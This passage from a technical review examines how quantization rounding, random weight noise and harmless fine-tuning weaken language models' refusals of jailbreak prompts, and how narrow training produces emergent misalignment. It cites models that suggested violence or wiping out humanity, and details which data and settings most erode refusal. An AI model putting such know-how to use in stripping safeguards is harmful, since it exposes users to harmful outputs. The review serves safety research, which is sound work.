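The six random draws average +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. If any change of this size had the same effect on these models, the random draws would have shifted them about as far as rounding did. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

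Llama's changes in compliance across the six random draws have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of that spread is sampling error from testing on only 400 prompts, and Kaya's intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for each draw. If random weight changes had no effect on compliance, the spread would be at most about 2 points. Subtracting the sampling variance (√(5.0² − 2.1²)) leaves a real spread of about 4.6 points. Three of the six draws are individually distinguishable from zero, two with less compliance and one with more. In Qwen2.5-3B, the spread is about 2 points and sampling error accounts for about 1.7, so there is little sign that its draws really differ.

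A random change of 9% in Llama's weights affects its compliance with jailbreaks, but whether compliance rises or falls varies from draw to draw. An average near zero could therefore make random changes of this size appear to have no effect.

Kaya's result does not show that rounding differs from a random change. In Llama, the real rounding error lies about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean of the random draws. With only six draws to estimate the spread, a seventh would land at least that far out about one time in seven. In Qwen2.5-3B, the chance is about one in 20. Kaya reports much narrower intervals for the difference between real and random errors, but those come from resampling the prompts and leave out the variation between draws.

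The choice of cases may also make rounding look more unusual than it is. Kaya built the full set of controls only for the two of the six combinations of model and setting that had the clearest shifts. Even if rounding were equivalent to noise, at least one of six rounding errors would often lie well away from the random average.

Some evidence conflicts with this. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared 4-bit rounding with Gaussian noise by looking at the first token of each reply. Rounding changed more decisions than their noise model predicted.

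The two kinds of random draw may also differ in Llama, where the shuffled errors averaged −4.8 points and the Gaussian ones +2.5. With three draws of each, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the gap is real, something that shuffling preserves, such as how the errors vary in size between groups, makes Llama refuse more. Even with all six draws combined, the true standard deviation could be from about 3 to 12 points.

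### A slope at the original weights

The scaled errors show how compliance changes along a straight line through the original weights. Suppose the change is a times E, so that a = 1 is ordinary rounding and a = −1 is the reversed error. For small changes,

shift ≈ a(g·E) + ½a²(EᵀHE)

Here g is the slope and H the curvature of the compliance rate at the original weights. Reversing the error changes the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the error doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

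In both models, reversing the error changed the sign of the estimate. If the original weights were at a flat optimum for refusal, g would be zero, only the second term would remain, and reversing the error would have the same effect as the error itself. In Llama, going from half the error to the full error multiplied the shift by about 1.8, and doubling the error again multiplied it by about 1.7. Both ratios are much closer to the factor of two expected from the first term alone than to the factor of four expected from the second.

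The slope and curvature terms can also be estimated separately. For Llama, the part of the shift that depends on sign is −7.0 points (interval −9.1 to −4.9), calculated as half the difference between the real and reversed results. The part that does not depend on sign is −3.3 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. The slope explains most of the shift, but there may also be some curvature.

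Likelihood behaved differently. In Llama, the half, full and double errors raised the average loss per token by 0.005, 0.038 and 0.224, and the reversed error raised it by 0.061. Likelihood seems to be near its best value in the original model, since errors in either direction make it worse and the damage grows at least as fast as the square of the error's size. The test partly guarantees this pattern, because Kaya measured likelihood on replies the original model had written.

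A slope in compliance is unsurprising, because developers train a model on an objective that may be only loosely related to how often it complies with these 400 prompts. At 45% compliance, the rate can rise or fall. Springer and colleagues' formula for expected harm assumes a model already at its best, so it does not apply here.

On plain harmful requests with no forced start, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with only 1.6% of the 562 requests, and the 4-bit copy complied with 4.3%. Because the original rate is already so close to zero, a change that strengthens refusal could barely lower it. This helps reconcile Kaya's results with the flat safety basin, which Peng and colleagues measured mainly on plain requests that the models almost always refused.

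The slope also explains why random draws of the same size have such different effects. As long as the response is linear, the effect of a change depends only on its component along g, a single direction that may involve every weight. By the √(d/n) rule, a random change to 3 billion weights typically has about 1/55,000 of its length along g, with either sign equally likely. A change made directly along g could in principle have the same effect while being tens of thousands of times shorter. On borderline prompts, then, small changes affect the behavior through about one direction, but moderate random noise still has a large enough component along it to produce a visible shift.

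Ordinary quality checks can miss such a shift. Applying half the rounding error to Llama changed its likelihood by only 0.005 but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) similarly reports that quantized models can keep low perplexity while their safety behavior degrades considerably.

### Why movement along the refusal direction did not predict behavior

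If rounding affects compliance by moving activations along the refusal direction, the size of that movement should predict how much compliance changes. Kaya measured how far each model's activations lay along this direction just before the reply began or, when the start of the reply was forced, just after the inserted tokens.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a lower average position did not always come with more compliance. As expected, rounding lowered the position by 0.80, half the rounding error lowered it by 0.36, double the error lowered it by 2.16, and the reversed error raised it by 0.13. But one draw of Gaussian noise lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither made the model more compliant. With a free start, standard rounding lowered the position further, by 1.42, with no significant change in behavior. Across 15 altered versions of the model, the correlation between movement and compliance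 was −0.44, which could be due to chance.

The correlation in Llama was slightly stronger, at −0.54, but the version with the largest change in behavior did not fit the pattern. Doubling the error lowered compliance by 17.8 points even though it moved the activations away from refusal.

Movement along the direction predicts the change in compliance poorly, partly because much of it seems to be a general response to disturbance. In Qwen, averaging the real and reversed results removes whatever depends on the sign of the error, and a fall of about 0.34 remains. The change in compliance, however, depends mainly on the sign. The average movement over all prompts also gives little information about the prompts close to the threshold, which are the ones that can cross it. Finally, rounding alters the later layers too, so the same position along the direction may no longer produce the same reply.

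*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found a more extreme mismatch. The refusal direction in each 4-bit model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even in models that had lost most of their refusals. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions align, but not how far activations lie along them or how later layers respond.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) distinguishes between a quantized model that stops recognizing danger and one that recognizes danger but complies anyway. To tell these failures apart, the paper examines which words a model is inclined to produce just before it replies. The model's position along a single refusal direction can't reliably distinguish them.

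### Other 4-bit methods and wider audits

Different 4-bit methods often move the same model differently, as they should if each rounding error is like a separate draw. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift, moving it by +4.8 points, but not Llama's, which it moved by only +1.0. GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2 points and broke Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M, a format used by the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly but changed the labels of 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts.

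MXFP4 is harder to explain this way. It lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points, more than standard rounding did, even though the two errors are nearly perpendicular (typical cosine 0.07). The MXFP4 error is about a quarter longer, which explains only a little of the difference. Llama may refuse more under some kinds of structured error, and the results from the shuffled draws also weakly suggest this.

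Kadadekar found a much wider range among six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. AWQ changed judged refusal by as much as 57 points and GPTQ by as much as 51, while no Q4_K_M model changed by more than 3. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models, refusal fell by at least 10 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed level or improved. Kadadekar does not report how far each method moved the weights, so the largest losses may come from unusually large weight changes or from changes of ordinary size that were particularly damaging.

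The two studies also disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, it refused 23 points less often after AWQ and 21 points less often after GPTQ. In Kaya's, it complied about as often after AWQ as before, and less often after GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and may have built their quantized copies differently, so knowing the method is not enough to predict how a particular copy will behave. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) also reports that two methods performed alike on one safety test but differently on another.

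Rounding to 4 bits seems to make very small models more compliant. Abbas and colleagues used automated labels and 100 human-labeled replies to estimate that it raised harmful compliance by an average of 2.6 percentage points across eight models. Failures to refuse rose significantly in four models and fell significantly in none. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the label changed on 28% of prompts and failures to refuse rose by 18.5 points, so roughly 23% of prompts lost a refusal and 5% gained one.

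This pattern is weaker evidence of a general tendency toward fewer refusals than it seems, because three of the four affected models belong to the same family. The test also used plain harmful requests, and some of the models refused over 90% of them before rounding, so refusals could fall much further than they could rise. On safe requests, where refusals had room to change in either direction, they rose significantly in two models and fell significantly in two.

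A higher rate of compliance with harmful requests can also come from a broken model. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured a rise of 20.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B, but 42% of the model's replies were so repetitive that they counted as incoherent. Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its compliance rose 4.3 points with standard 4-bit rounding and fell 3.7 points with AWQ. With 300 prompts, those changes amount to only 13 and 11 replies, so they may just be replies flipping at random.

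*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that safety in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly shifted little in English but fell more in other languages. GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. The model was already much less safe in Korean and Arabic, so more of its replies may have been close to the threshold.

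Al Hakim and colleagues also tried keeping the 60% of weights that mattered most for safety and fairness at full precision and rounding the rest with AWQ. With this method, 89% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies in Arabic were safe, compared with 32% for the original model and 25% with ordinary AWQ. The protected weights kept their original values, so the rise from 32% to 89% must have come from rounding errors in the other 40%. This again suggests that the original weights were not at an optimum for safety.

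In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on ordinary text and found that the methods mostly did badly on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82. Which inputs are most affected therefore seems to depend largely on the model. Kaya's controls suggest that whether compliance goes up or down depends more on the particular error than on the model. But that evidence comes from only six random draws in each of two models with about 3 billion parameters, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison in a larger model.

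## Ordinary fine-tuning, which finds the target without aiming at it

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can remove most of its refusals, although a random change of moderate size to its weights almost never does. In some experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success by about 70 percentage points, while in others it had no measurable effect. Researchers disagree about the cause, but there is good evidence that training moves the weights toward sensitive directions far more than random changes would.

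### What harmless training does to refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular sets of harmless instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score how harmful the replies were. The models became less likely to refuse, though the change was smaller than after training on openly harmful examples. The researchers suggested that the models were forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

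Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on random Alpaca examples. They compared training all the weights with training low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add a trained low-rank change to them. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Attack success after 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU after 100 examples | After 5,000 |
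|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapters | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapters | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Before training, attack success was 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen, and their MMLU scores were 68.6% and 74.3%.

Llama lost general ability as well as safety. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and Llama lost about 31% of its measured ability above that level after 100 examples and nearly all of it after 5,000. Qwen lost only about 9% after 100 examples, so its result is better evidence that harmless training can damage refusal in particular.

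Guo and colleagues also used harsh training settings. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and leveled off above 0.00005. Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and at batches of 10 to 20. Those examples were selected for the harm they do, so the peaks may lie elsewhere for random examples. Still, Guo and colleagues trained all the weights at a rate of 0.00005 in batches of 20, close to the worst settings in these tests.

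Training an adapter on ordinary data often does little harm to a model's safety behavior. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Its average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to only 2.4% of requests after adapter training on 1,000 clean examples.

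But training with adapters can still make a model less safe. Orgad and colleagues trained three larger models on Dolly with adapters of rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.0005, and their average harmfulness rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adapter training on school mathematics also weakened refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to *RefusalGuard* (2026).

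A single attack success rate can greatly overstate or understate how much of a model's refusal has gone, because the result also depends on the choice of test. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training a speech model on selected harmless recordings raised attack success on AdvBench from 4.6% to 71.2%. On a second set of spoken harmful requests, the rate rose only from 14.2% to 15.3%.

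None of these experiments compares updates of equal length. Adapters may do less harm because they restrict the direction of the change, or because they change the weights less.

### What a random update would do

Springer and colleagues measure sensitivity with the Fisher matrix, which describes how sharply a model's behavior changes in each direction. For a given prompt and reply, the gradient of the reply's log-probability is a vector g with one entry per weight. The Fisher matrix is an average over prompts and over the model's own replies:

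F = average of g gᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv equals the average of (g·v)². This average is large if a small move along v makes the model's usual replies much more or less likely, and zero if the move has no effect. The eigenvectors of F are n perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. The trace of F, Tr(F), is the sum of these curvatures.

If the model starts at its best on a safety behavior, a small change Δ to the weights does harm of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The average curvature is Tr(F)/n, so Springer and colleagues' theorem for random updates of length η becomes

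expected harm ≈ η² Tr(F) / 2n

If refusal is equally sensitive to 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random step does one seven-millionth as much harm to it as a step of the same length within those directions. Training that behaved like a random step would therefore leave refusal intact.

Springer and colleagues argue that the theorem fails for real training because updates have structure and because the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move. They also point out that safety often fails suddenly, whereas the theorem predicts gradual decline. This last argument is weak because attack success can jump even when the underlying loss changes smoothly, as the experiments with random noise showed.

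### How curvature could bend training toward the target

The simplest way for the prediction to fail is that the fine-tuning gradient already has a substantial component in the sensitive directions. The weights then move into them at a steady rate, and harm grows with t², where t is training time. Springer and colleagues treat this case as trivial. They ask instead how training could do harm when its gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to every sensitive direction, and they give three conditions under which it would:

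1. A few directions hold nearly all the curvature of the safety behavior.
2. The fine-tuning gradient at the original weights is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient changes in a way that accelerates them into those directions. The acceleration, weighted by curvature, is at least γ.

They call the third condition curvature coupling. To see what it does, let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After a short time t of gradient descent, the weights have moved by

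−t g + ½t² H g + smaller terms

The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. In the sensitive directions, the term −t g contributes almost nothing, because of the second condition. The next term contributes a curvature-weighted distance of at least ½γt². Harm is half the square of that distance, so it is at least about

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Harm therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. A defense that only removes the sensitive part of the starting gradient would not prevent this, because the sensitive part appears later in training.

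The fourth-power law holds for a limited period of training at best. If the starting gradient has a small curvature-weighted component ε in the sensitive directions, the steady drift εt exceeds ½γt² until t reaches 2ε/γ. The law can hold only after that point and before terms that were initially smaller become dominant.

The proof also has a gap at short times. It subtracts an error proportional to t³, which is larger than any multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough, so the lower bound on harm falls below zero and no longer guarantees any harm. The law might still hold if the errors cancel, but the proof does not show that they do. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas developers usually train with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight.

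Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable, but even if their proof is sound, it is inevitable only where all three conditions hold. They did not measure the curvature coupling, because computing it for a large model takes too much computation, and they do not report how close to perpendicular the gradient was when training began. Their experiments therefore test parts of the account but not its distinctive mechanism.

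### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, with adapters and with all weights free, then collected replies to the 520 AdvBench requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapters | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
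| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. But when Llama was trained with adapters on summaries or mathematics, its score was 1.10, slightly below the starting score of 1.11. Training on mathematics damaged Qwen far more than Llama, though Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the difference.

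To connect the damage to geometry, the team computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each weight update Δ. The score is twice the harm that the quadratic formula predicts. They approximated it by compressing each weight matrix's update and gradients to 4,096 random coordinates. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the openly harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice than for the summaries, the mathematics and the random Alpaca examples. When they trained adapters instead, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness.

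The exception under full training was the selected Alpaca set, whose overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. He, Xia and Henderson had picked those 100 harmless examples in 2024 because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. The exception matters because this is the only damaging set made up of harmless examples. The financial and medical sets contain deliberately bad advice, which can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of that advice.

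The score also does poorly on mathematics data in Qwen. It groups this data with the benign data, but fine-tuning on it raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, compared with 3.98 for openly harmful answers. The score seems more useful for identifying data with harmful content than for explaining why harmless data does harm.

Springer and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure with adapters. Adapters may introduce strong new directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture, or curvature coupling, which the score leaves out, may matter more when training can move only in restricted ways. Either could be true, but the second would make the theory hard to refute, because unmeasured curvature coupling could explain every case that the score misses.

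### How concentrated the sensitive directions are

The low-rank condition has more direct support, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe replies and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. But 100 gradients span at most 100 directions, so the estimate could show at most 100 sensitive directions among the 4,096 coordinates, even if there were more.

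Guo and colleagues made a fairer test by comparing refusals with answers to science questions, using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusal and 27% for science. Refusal is more concentrated, although its estimated rank of 8 is not far below the 11 for science. Part of the difference may come from wording, because refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar replies produce similar gradients.

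Guo and colleagues also found that the Fisher matrix changes during training, as Springer and colleagues' theory requires. After 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for the last layer's output matrix had risen by a factor of 11.2 for refusal but only 1.2 for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks refusal by making the last layers newly sensitive.

The rise in sensitivity could instead be a result of weakened refusal. The gradients were calculated from fixed refusals, and they are small when the model gives those refusals a high probability. As fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the gradients grow, and so does the estimated curvature. To show that sensitivity causes the failure, one would have to find that it rises before refusal weakens.

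### Whether the drift starts late

Curvature coupling predicts that if the starting gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the weights will move along those directions slowly at first and then faster.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned models on unsafe answers and used the resulting weight change as a "danger" direction. They then trained the original models on harmless data, using adapters, and measured how far the weights moved in that direction. When they trained Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the movement was fastest at the start, reaching 6.0, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1.

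The drift has a component along the danger direction from the start, which is the opposite of what curvature coupling predicts. The late collapse in safety looks more like a model reaching the edge of its safety basin. The test is indirect, though, because the danger direction need not lie within the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix.

A movement this large is hard to explain as a random update. Random noise of size s on every weight has a component of about s along any fixed direction, so moving the model 6.0 along the danger direction would take noise of about 6 on each weight. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that noise is 300 times as large. Even if this calculation is off by a factor of ten, a random change that moved the model that far would destroy it.

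This movement may not be specific to danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built the danger directions by training a model to imitate example answers, the same method they used for harmless data. For comparison, they built a "safety" direction by training a model to prefer one answer over another. Harmless training hardly moved the model along the safety direction, but the difference in method may explain this. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates share their main directions, which also suggests that the movement may not be specific to danger.

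An update can also overlap with harmful updates without causing harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared updates to one type of matrix in Llama 3.1 8B after 25 steps. The update from ordinary Alpaca examples had cosine similarities of 0.11 and 0.29 with updates from two harmful datasets, and the two harmful updates had a similarity of 0.26 with each other. A harmless update can resemble a harmful one about as much as two harmful ones resemble each other. Some of this similarity probably comes from starting every run with the same adapters. Yet training on the same source examples left refusal intact in the longer run described earlier.

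### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Another possible explanation is that some harmless training examples produce gradients or activations close to those of harmful examples, so training on them has similar effects. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes data similarity among the factors that determine how much safety a model loses as it gains a new skill.

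Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning data must resemble harmful data to weaken safety. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second way of choosing low-risk examples gave 66.7%. In a version of the model with extra safety training, that second method led to a slightly higher attack success rate than random choice, 70.6% compared with 63.4%. Similarity to harmful data can make the damage worse, but it is not required under these settings.

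With adapters, the choice of examples can matter far more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how much its gradient points along the danger direction rather than the safety direction. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Alpaca examples from the highest-scoring group or 1,000 from the lowest. Attack success was 65.8% after training on the high-scoring examples and 0.4% after training on the low-scoring ones. With Dolly examples, the figures were 79.8% and 4.7%.

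The two studies differ on how much careful data selection protects refusal. Guo and colleagues' harsher training may have damaged refusal regardless of the data, just as it damaged knowledge. Their method of ranking examples may also have been worse.

A related explanation is that the loss of safety depends on how far an example forces the model to change. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen by the length of their gradients. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the longest-gradient examples, 12.7% with randomly chosen ones and 5.8% with those of medium gradient length. Many of the long-gradient examples had much shorter answers than a chat model would normally write.

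Bach, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that examples with long gradients pull a model back toward its behavior before safety training. Their evidence is modest. The measured distance from the pretrained model's outputs was 0.14 after training on these examples, 0.15 after training on randomly chosen ones and 0.18 after training on ones with middling gradients. Longer gradients also tend to move the weights further, but this may not fully explain the result, because the team reports that capping gradient length did not give enough protection.

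Wang, Hu and colleagues argue for a more specific cause, that harm depends on whether training replaces a refusal with an answer, even when the request is harmless. In three models, training on harmless requests that models had tended to refuse weakened the refusal of harmful ones, though less than training on openly harmful data did. Ordinary Alpaca data rarely replaces a refusal with an answer, which would explain its mild effect in their tests. But this would not explain why random Alpaca examples did severe damage when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights.

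### Refusal that depends on the first few words

A model writes its reply one word at a time, and each word affects those that follow. If safety training mainly taught the model to open its reply to a harmful request with an apology, fine-tuning would need to change only that opening to undo the refusal. Nearly every harmless training example begins by answering, so even unrelated data would train the model away from the opening words that refusal depends on.

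Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B begin each reply with words such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples before fine-tuning on harmless data, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version trained on only 256. The opening thus explains most of the lost refusals, though less fully in the second model.

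The fine-tuned models also seem to recognize harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts stay clearly separated in the activations, while the tendency to comply rises. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusal still grows through the layers, but the signal for compliance grows more. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to zero. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful.

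Guo and colleagues also copied the intact model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the intact model's preference for refusal words over compliance words, which they take as evidence that the last layer causes the failure. The evidence is weak because the last layer's activations at that point almost completely determine the first word, so copying them would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage was.

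### Experiments that would separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions, but they can all be partly true. Similar examples could have their strongest effect on the opening words, and curvature could strengthen that effect as training continues.

One could test whether curvature is essential by moving a model in a straight line along its first gradient, as far as ordinary training would take it, and comparing the harm with that of ordinary training. If curvature is essential, the straight move should do little harm and ordinary training much more. If both do similar harm, the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive directions, and there is no need to explain how it bends toward them.

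If the loss of refusal depends on training the opening words of replies, leaving those words out of the training loss should protect refusal even when the model learns the task equally well. If it depends instead on how closely the training examples resemble harmful ones, removing the most harmful-looking examples should protect refusal even if every remaining reply begins by answering.

All of these tests need updates of equal length. A further control would adapt Kaya's method for rounding errors by shuffling the entries of a fine-tuning update within each matrix. That keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. If the shuffled update leaves refusal intact, the pattern causes the harm. If the shuffled update does similar damage, the size of the update is enough to explain the result.

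### Why a training step is not a random draw

The form of the gradient gives a general reason to expect the pattern to matter. At one position in a text, a weight matrix receives an activation vector v. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with each of the matrix's outputs. The gradient for the matrix is then δvᵀ, a rank-one matrix. A training step of size η subtracts ηδvᵀ from the weights. When a different prompt later produces an activation x, the matrix's output changes by

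−η(v·x)δ

The effect on the new prompt depends on v·x, the overlap between its activation and the training example's. Prompts share a chat format and much else, so this overlap is often far from zero even when one prompt asks for a recipe and the other for a weapon. The update then shifts the new prompt's output in the same direction, −δ, that made the training answer more likely. If that shift favors answering directly, it does so on harmful requests too. Random noise E instead changes the output by Ex, which has no systematic relation to answering or refusing.

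Training steps also accumulate differently from random ones. If many steps share a component, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the components of independent random steps partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for about 6,250 steps, so a fully consistent component would end up about 79 times as large as one that varied at random.

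These effects may also help explain why freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal did not protect refusal from fine-tuning on 100 examples, since fine-tuning pushes the unfrozen weights in the same kind of way.

The random-update theorem can be generalized to cover this. Let C be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the updates that a given kind of training produces. For small updates, and a model that starts at its best on refusal, the expected harm is

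½ Tr(FC)

For random updates of length η, C is η²/n times the identity matrix, which recovers the theorem. In fine-tuning, C puts much more weight on some directions than on others, so the result depends on whether F is large in those directions. The size of the target depends only on F, but predicting the harm from fine-tuning also requires C, which depends on the data, the optimizer and whether training uses adapters.

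Geneticists face a milder version of this problem when some sites mutate more often than others. They can often estimate the mutation rates once and reuse them, but C changes with every dataset. Even with two sets of 1,000 examples both drawn from Alpaca, the same training produced one model that complied with 66% of harmful requests and another that complied with almost none.

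## Small changes that alter more than refusal

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, and a single rank-one change to its weights can be enough. A small structured change can therefore alter a model's general character as well as its refusals. This result doesn't show how often random changes would do the same. The closest test so far used a harmless trait, a hidden preference for pandas. After training had instilled the preference, random changes made it much stronger or weaker, but they did not create it.

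### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money and advocating wiping out humanity.

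Most later studies score the effect as Betley and colleagues did. A second model rates each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of replies that count as misaligned depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

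Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced stronger cases by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on the bad medical advice. About 22% of its replies to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice.

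Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal are partly separate. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests. However, Springer and colleagues found that training on similar data badly damaged refusal in two smaller models. Orgad and colleagues found a sparse set of weights whose removal before training reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the later training used a different kind of bad advice. Removing random weights, or the weights that support harmful answers to harmful requests, did not have this effect.

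Even broad misalignment is made up of different behaviors that can worsen separately. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which behaviors had worsened. A count of the weights responsible for the overall rate could therefore miss weights responsible for a particular behavior.

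### What a rank-one change shows

Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B. Another replication, *emergent misalignment on a budget*, found that adapters in a single layer were enough to produce the effect, but adding one fixed vector to the activations only partly reproduced it.

Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code:

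| Adapter rank | Misaligned replies | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

Training all the weights on the same data gave only 0.3%, even though it moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapters did. The direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a misaligned "persona" that the model already contains.

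The trend with rank may not hold in general. The same experiment in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave low rates at every rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports noisy results across ranks and significant misalignment even at high ranks, which the limited freedom of low-rank updates would not explain by itself.

The rank-one result shows that the broad change in behavior needs very few degrees of freedom in the weights. It does not show that the weight change is small in length, since Rao and colleagues multiplied their rank-one adapter by a large scaling factor. It is also little help in estimating how likely a random weight change is to cause misalignment, because the adapter's direction came from training. As with the edit that erases the refusal direction, random noise would almost never reproduce a particular rank-one change, though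 it could still cause misalignment in other ways.

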